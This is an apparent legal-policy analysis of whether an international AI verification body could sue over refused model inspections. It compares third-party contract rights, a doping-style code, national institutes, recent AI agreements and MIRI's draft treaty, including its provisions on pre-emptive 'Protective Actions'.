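Neither the public nor a verification body signs a contract between D and an evaluator. English law has let outsiders enforce some contracts since 1999. The contract must identify the outsiders by name, class or description, and it must either expressly allow them to enforce it or appear to give them a benefit that the parties meant them to be able to enforce. American courts similarly distinguish people whom the parties intended to benefit from people who merely happen to benefit. A customer who bought D's model because of the safe report would probably be in the second group.

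An international verification body could easily get around this by insisting that every access contract name it as a beneficiary with the right to demand the model, the records and an unredacted copy of the report. The private evaluator would do the testing, and the body could sue if the evaluator was too dependent on D to do so. D would object to giving two organisations the right to sue it for the same breach, so the contract should let only one of them claim any particular loss. The terms would also have to be public, or at least known to the body, so that it could enforce them.

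### A doping code for AI developers

A private AI foundation could try to copy WADA's whole system. Developers would sign a code requiring honest submissions and arbitration of disputes. The White House accord of September 2026 might be a starting point, because its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have linked their evaluation programmes to it. The accord would still need an arbitrator and a penalty.

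The penalty is the difficult part, because AI has no equivalent of the Olympic Games from which a developer could be excluded. Cloud companies would be the closest equivalent to the sports federations. If they signed the code and promised not to rent large clusters of chips to a developer that had broken it, D would lose computing power it could not easily replace. But the biggest cloud companies also build AI models or own shares in companies that do, so D would claim, perhaps correctly, that its competitors had conspired to cut it off.

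Competition law would apply to an AI code that penalises developers. In 2006, the European Court of Justice ruled on a challenge to anti-doping penalties by two long-distance swimmers who had tested positive. It held that sports rules are not exempt from competition law, but upheld the penalties because the rules had a legitimate aim and the swimmers had not shown that they were excessive. An AI code would be more likely to survive a similar challenge if independent arbitrators decided who had broken it and if the penalty ended when the developer complied. A permanent ban imposed by a committee of rival companies would probably fail.

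Hospitals, banks and government departments might be better enforcers, since most do not compete with D. Each could decide separately to buy only from developers that had signed the code. D could manage without any one of these customers, but it would face more pressure if a large government made the code a condition of all its AI contracts.

### Why does a national institute's claim belong to its state?

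Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so if State A broke a promise to let the institute test a model, Britain would be the injured party in international law. Ministers would decide whether to protest, negotiate or sue. The same issue would arise in domestic law if the institute made a contract with Developer D, because it would sign in the name of the minister or the Crown.

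Dependence on ministers has some benefits. Parliament could give the institute a statutory right to demand models from companies that sell in Britain, which no private evaluator can give itself. The institute could also rely on Britain's state immunity in foreign courts, although most countries make an exception for commercial contracts. Institutes in other countries may have more independence if national law makes them separate legal persons, but they would still need their governments to bring a claim against another state.

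The international network that links such institutes cannot sue in its own name. Membership does not guarantee access either. In September 2026, for example, Britain had to wait for new American models.

The members could do more if each signed its own agreement with D. They could all ask for the same terms, including a right to share results with the others. Without that right, an institute that discovered the false records might not be allowed to tell its partners. If one government was reluctant to confront D, another could sue under its own contract, using evidence from all the members.

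They could also borrow FATF's method and publish a joint list of developers that had refused access or supplied the wrong model. The network would not need legal personality, because each government would act on the list under its own law, for example by barring a listed developer from public contracts. D should get a chance to respond before it is listed, and a clear way to get off the list. The members would also have to agree to list D. A government whose economy depended on D would probably object, so the rules should let the others publish without its consent.

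## What do AI agreements and draft treaties provide, and what would they need?

No AI agreement that states have signed so far is known to give a verification body the right to bring a claim. The most detailed enforcement rules are in a draft treaty that no state has adopted, and even that draft lets only member states start a dispute.

Twenty-nine states signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Konstantinos Magliveras, an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, has described the agreement's main articles. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration, in November 2026. The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that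 wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| | World AI Cooperation Organization | Council of Europe convention | Paris Call | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | No clause in Magliveras's account | Creates no new organisation | Creates no body | No clause in the article that sets up the agency |
| Duties owed to the body | Annual contributions | Reports to a conference of the parties | None | Access within 24 hours, and contributions |
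| Dispute clause | None in Magliveras's account | Negotiation, or other peaceful means the parties choose | None | Members take concerns to a council |
| Power over developers | None in Magliveras's account | Each party decides how to deal with companies | Voluntary promises by the companies that signed | Tests of declared models, and bans that members enforce |
| Sanctions | None in Magliveras's account | None | None | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, calls for sanctions, possibly force |

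### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The new organisation's job is cooperation rather than verification, and according to Magliveras it deals only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help governments build expertise, align technical standards and encourage open-source development. Its purposes include addressing AI risks collectively, but Magliveras lists neither inspection nor testing among its functions, so it has no inspectors whom State A could refuse to admit.

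The agreement calls the body an "independent intergovernmental international organization", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). This suggests the founders meant it to have legal personality. A headquarters agreement with China could remove any doubt. The New Development Bank (2022), founded by five large emerging economies and also based in Shanghai, has an agreement with China that recognises its international legal personality.

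At least five more states signed on 31 July, including Iran and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). But the organisation can start work as soon as three states ratify, and Magliveras thinks this could cause trouble. Its council decides by consensus, or by two-thirds of the members present and voting if consensus fails, and two-thirds of the members make a quorum. With three members, two would be enough to meet, and if one of them abstained the other could decide alone. If all 29 original signatories had joined, 20 could meet and 14 could carry a decision. (Magliveras says 13, but that is slightly less than two-thirds of 20.)

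With so few members, the organisation would also struggle to win recognition from outsiders, although its membership is open to every state.

The financial rules suit a cooperation body better than an inspectorate. The organisation may accept money from companies and individuals if its council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A verification body that took money from Developer D would struggle to convince others that its reports on D were independent.

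The council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could probably set up a testing laboratory for members that want one. It could not use this power to give the laboratory a right to enter members' data centres, because members have not agreed to that. They would have to sign a protocol or separate agreements like the IAEA's.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union. The Council of Europe announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026.

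The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more, including three from member states. Until then, signatories only have to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, cited by Portfolio, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mainly lets governments show support for an idea.

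Even if it entered into force, the convention would not create an inspectorate. The parties would meet in a conference, which Portfolio describes as neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. The conference could interpret the convention, follow how governments apply it and gradually develop shared expectations. Each party would have to report to the conference and set up its own oversight mechanism. If two parties disagreed, they would have to seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. Either one could therefore prevent a binding ruling by rejecting every method that leads to one.

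Developer D's duties under the convention would depend on where it operates. Each party must say whether it will apply the convention's rules to private companies or deal with them in some other way. Norway has declared that it will apply the rules, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". A company that hid a model from evaluators might therefore face a large fine in the EU and no comparable penalty in another country, even though the EU and that country had both kept their promises. The convention does not cover national defence.

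### The Paris Call

Unlike a treaty, the Paris Call includes commitments by developers. The companies promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

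The first promise is firmer than the second. If D had signed, it could say that a test of its best model was not appropriate, or that its existing contracts already provided enough access. Concealing what that model could do would be harder to justify. But the declaration does not specify who should receive the information, and a political declaration of this kind does not normally create duties that a court will enforce. It also does not create a body. The signatories agree only that it is worth exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incident reports would help. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

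Governments have published different texts of the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add a fourth, verification. The lists of signatories also differ. Canada's has six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which could explain the extra governments, but not why the Dutch list omits Sakana AI or why Canada's text omits verification. If the Paris Call were binding, a Canadian lawyer could argue that Canada had never agreed to make verification a priority. A treaty would avoid this problem by specifying which text is authentic.

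Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

MIRI's draft exists in two versions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) appeared in November 2025. The book version states that its drafters are not well versed in international law and expect experts to rework the text.

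Both versions ban the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They also restrict research and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The November version prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². But the two versions provide for very different institutions.

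| | Book version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | An International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors | A technical body that coordinates work by the parties |
| Executive council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority vote | Consensus |
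| Amendments | All parties must accept them | The council can adopt them by consensus |

In both versions, once the council approves a challenge inspection of a suspected site, the state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and inspect the people and vehicles leaving it. A state can receive at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

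The inspected state and the state that requested the visit must both approve the team. The draft tries to prevent delay by having the institution keep lists of approved inspectors, but the inspected state could still reject everyone on the list who understood its chips. The council can also approve inspections that no state requested, based on the institution's own analysis, but the text leaves a gap here because there is no requesting state to approve the team.

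A dispute begins when one party raises a concern about another. The accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The drafters took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and think even five may be too long for AI. If the answer does not settle the matter, the complaining party can ask the council to help adjudicate. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The drafters kept the deadlines short partly so that governments would wait for a ruling instead of acting alone.

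The agency cannot raise a concern itself. It can pass evidence to the council, which may lead to an inspection, but if State A refuses the inspection, another party has to complain. The book version still gives the agency an argument that State A owed it access, because the 24 hours run from the agency's call for an inspection and its officials make up the team. State A would answer that the treaty gives only parties the right to complain. Neither version includes a court or arbitrators, so the agency could make its argument only in letters.

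In the November version, the institution would have almost no grievances of its own, because the United States and China run their own verification efforts, supply auditors to high-risk organisations and conduct interviews with researchers. If State A turned away an American inspector, the United States would have the complaint. And because the council acts by consensus, neither the United States nor China could face a challenge inspection that it opposed. Scher and colleagues defend this structure by arguing that it centralises only what it must, and that each power will want assurance based on its own analysis. They are probably right about what the two governments would accept, but the structure would put the other members at a serious disadvantage, because the council could also amend the agreement without asking them.

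Some proposals include a judicial body, such as the International AI Tribunal in *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024. A verification body could bring its own claims before such a tribunal only if the treaty allowed it to.

### Can a treaty authorise pre-emptive force?

Article XII of both MIRI versions lets a party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits. These actions can include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The target may be a state that never joined the treaty or one that has left.

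The draft requires the action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first unless there is no time. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory. Other parties agree not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression, and the council reviews it afterwards.

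The drafters' main reason is deterrence. They think states would attack a superintelligence project anyway once they understood the danger, and that a government is less likely to start such a project if it knows this in advance. They want the threat to deter even leaders who believe their project would benefit everyone. Other arms agreements leave this kind of threat unstated, but the drafters argue that an explicit rule also makes it possible to set limits and detect misuse.

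The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack. They usually cite a formula from a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain, which requires that the need be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation. Far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it argued that it was preventing a future nuclear attack, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

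States cannot solve this problem by agreeing among themselves that a Protective Action is not aggression. Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' duties under the Charter prevail over their duties under any other treaty. Most lawyers also regard the ban on aggression as a rule that no treaty can override. A party might argue that State A consented to the strike when it joined the treaty. But lawyers disagree about how far a government can consent in advance to an attack on its own territory, and State A would presumably withdraw its consent once it learned of the attack. The consent argument also would not apply to a state that never joined the treaty.

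The best reply to these objections is that the usual test of imminence assumes a victim can still respond when the attack begins. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, the last chance to act might come during its training. That argument is serious for anyone who accepts the premise, but the draft covers far more than that situation, because it presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A company that trained a weather-forecasting model slightly over the threshold could therefore make its country a possible target.

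The precedents are weaker than the drafters suggest. The drafters cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but these show only that states sometimes use force against weapons programmes, not that the law allows it. The UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea, which they also cite, had a much better legal basis because the Security Council adopted them.

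Protective Actions would also give governments more reason to keep inspectors out, because an inspection report might help target a strike. The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites left the IAEA with less access. In the draft, the council that receives the inspectors' findings can also recommend an attack. An inspection body would be more likely to keep its access under a treaty that separates its findings from any decision to use force.

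### Clauses that would give a body usable standing

The treaties and drafts so far all lack something a body would need to bring a claim. The clauses below would supply what is missing. None of them requires a new kind of law, but states would have to give something up to accept each one.

| Clause in plain words | What it costs states |
|---|---|
| The body is a legal person in international law and in each member's national law. It can make contracts, own property and bring legal proceedings. | Their courts have to hear the body, and their companies may face it as a claimant. |
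| Each member owes access to the body and to every other member. Refusing access is a breach, whatever is inside the building. | A state with nothing to hide can still lose a case. |
| The director can bring a claim over refused access without a vote. | Governments lose control of the timing, even during trade talks or an election. |
| Every member accepts binding arbitration of these claims when it joins. An outside official appoints any missing arbitrator, and the tribunal rules within 30 days. | Outsiders make decisions about sensitive sites, and the state cannot delay them by staying away. |
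| A standing arbitrator can order a member to preserve records within three days of a refusal. | Data centre operators must store more data and suspend routine deletion. |
| A member can claim a security exemption for a named site, but an agreed expert checks the claim. | The state must admit that the site exists and reveal something about its use. |
| Each member passes a law that makes developers give the body accurate records and the right model. | The government has to pass and enforce the law, and may have to defend it against companies in court. |
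| If a member ignores a ruling, its benefits under the treaty stop unless two-thirds of members vote to continue them. | A government may have to cut off an ally after losing the vote. |

The first clause is the easiest for governments to accept, since UN agencies already have nearly the same one under the 1947 convention. The second should also be acceptable to a government that intends to admit inspectors, since it mostly clarifies who can complain if the government refuses them entry.

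The third and fourth clauses are much harder to negotiate, and each is weak without the other. A director who can act without a vote but has no tribunal can only send protests. If the treaty provides a tribunal but requires a council vote before any claim, State A's allies can block the case. Negotiators who can get only part of the package could limit both clauses to declared sites, where members have already agreed to inspection, and leave suspected hidden sites to the council.

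Members should get something in return for accepting the body's right to sue. The most valuable concession would probably be a right to bring claims against the body, with a fund to pay for leaks and damage. A member would find the body's right to sue easier to accept if it could use the same tribunal against an inspector who copied its model weights. The fund would cost members money, and a large leak could exhaust it, so the treaty would need a cap on payouts and a rule on whether members must pay anything above it.

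The treaty should also prohibit reservations to these clauses, or a state could join and opt out of arbitration on the same day.

### The refused inspection, day by day

Suppose that State A has accepted all these clauses and its officials turn inspectors away from a declared data centre on a Monday morning.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The director protests in writing and demands that State A preserve its job logs and power records. |
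| 2 | State A must give written reasons or ask its own courts for a warrant. |
| 3 | The standing arbitrator orders State A to keep the records and leave the chips in place. |
| 14 | The inspectors are still outside. The director reports the refusal to every member and files a claim. |
| 44 | The tribunal rules that State A must let them in. |
| 47 | State A's last day to comply. If it does not, its benefits stop unless two-thirds of members object. |

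This would be very fast for international law. An arbitration on the IAEA's standard terms could take three months just to form a full tribunal, and The Gambia's case against Myanmar took seven years. The procedure in the book version of MIRI's draft is faster at first. If State B requested a challenge inspection on day 0, the council could vote on day 1 and access would be due on day 2. But if State A refused, State B would have to raise a concern and wait up to five days for an explanation, and the council would then have no deadline for its decision.

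All of these procedures are slow compared with AI training runs. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A data centre with 10,000 of them, running at half their rated speed, would finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the November draft, in just over two days. The run could end before the standing arbitrator signed the first order. A run a hundred times larger would take the same data centre nearly eight months, so a ruling on day 44 could still stop it. With 100,000 chips, however, the larger run would take about 23 days.

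The claim would therefore often come too late to prevent the violation. It could still help the body recover the records, establish who was responsible and make a second run harder to hide. To stop the first run, the body would need equipment already inside the building, such as cameras or power sensors that send an alert when State A disconnects them. A treaty that combined such equipment with a preservation order would be more useful than one that shortened the arbitration from 30 days to 20.

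Longer proceedings have another drawback, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that requires a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations today would require about 5 × 10²⁰ after seven years, far below even the draft's threshold for monitoring. A court that took seven years might order inspectors into a large data centre when a much smaller one would be enough to train the model. The estimate is an average over past years, so progress could now be faster. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this decline, but a treaty without such restrictions would have to keep lowering its thresholds.

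### Should the body have a right to sue at all?

An alternative is a body that only finds facts. Its inspectors would report what they saw, or that a state had kept them out, and governments would decide what to do next.

The main reason to give the body more power is that governments often have good political reasons to do nothing, or to delay for months as the IAEA's board did with Iran. A director who can bring a claim without a vote does not have to wait for them. Defenders of fact-finding would reply that the director still needs those governments afterwards, because they would have to put pressure on State A if it ignored the ruling. They also fund the body, and if most of them opposed the claim, they could vote down the next budget even after the director won.

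This reply is strongest for a disputed accusation, such as one about a secret training run, and weaker for a refusal to open a declared site, because members have already agreed on the rule and the facts are usually simple. By backing a claim over such a refusal, members would be supporting the inspection system rather than the director's theory about State A.

A tribunal could also provide a finding that did not come from State A's rivals. State A can dismiss a council vote as politics and accuse inspectors of exaggerating, but it would find it harder to dismiss arbitrators it had helped to choose. But inspectors may look less neutral once their employer becomes a party to a legal case. Aviation has tried to avoid this problem through international standards, which say that the sole purpose of an official accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Pilots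 and engineers may speak more freely as a result. D's engineers might likewise tell evaluators about a dangerous flaw if they did not expect their words to appear in a legal claim.

The body could protect some of that candour by keeping its legal office apart from its inspectors and promising not to use safety interviews in litigation. Once State A has locked inspectors out, little cooperation is left to damage at that site. The greater risk is that other members will become more guarded during ordinary visits. Nobody can measure this risk from the IAEA's experience, because the agency is not known to have used its right to arbitration, and states may therefore not take that right seriously.

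Letting the body bring claims itself could help or harm small states. A small member may be afraid to accuse a powerful neighbour, and would benefit if the body brought the claim instead. But the body might find it easier to sue small members than large ones. The International Criminal Court's investigations were all in African countries until 2016, and several African governments accused it of bias. Choosing inspection sites at random and requiring the director to treat every refusal the same way would reduce this risk, but not if the largest states had never accepted the tribunal.

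Litigation can expose secrets too. State A would ask why inspectors chose its site, and the answer might reveal a satellite's capabilities or the name of an employee. Governments that share intelligence usually forbid the recipient to pass it on without permission, so some would stop helping a body that might have to disclose its files. The body can largely avoid this by bringing only claims about routine visits to declared sites. To win such a case, it needs the treaty, the inspectors' credentials and a record of what happened at the gate. If it sued over a hidden site that a spy had discovered, it might have to choose between protecting the spy and proving the claim.

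Opponents could add that a lawsuit gives State A an excuse to wait. Its ministers could refuse to discuss the inspection while the case was pending, and friendly governments could postpone sanctions until the ruling. The treaty can deal with most of this by requiring reports, publication and council decisions to go ahead regardless of any claim. Governments could still cite the case as a reason for patience, though they would probably find another reason without it.

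The United States and China might refuse to join, which is the hardest objection to answer. In 1985 the United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. China refused to take part in the Philippines' arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award. Yet both countries joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has intrusive inspections but no compulsory court. They could plausibly join a treaty modelled on it, but might not join one with all the clauses above.

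Both countries have accepted binding rulings when they wanted the benefits that came with them. Both joined the World Trade Organization, whose panels have decided many disputes between them. But the United States disabled the organisation's appeal stage in 2019 by blocking the appointment of judges, which shows how easily a large power can reverse its position. Access to chips might persuade many other governments to accept a tribunal, but probably not the United States.

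Drafters could put the right to sue in an optional protocol, a separate agreement that members may sign alongside the main treaty. The United States and China could then accept inspections without accepting the tribunal, and the director could bring claims only against states that had signed the protocol. This would leave the two most important countries outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, possibly for good. But a treaty that covers their data centres and provides only for reporting refused inspections is worth more than a treaty with an excellent tribunal that neither country joins. If the two were unlikely to join in any case, the other members would have much less reason to leave the right to sue out of the main treaty.
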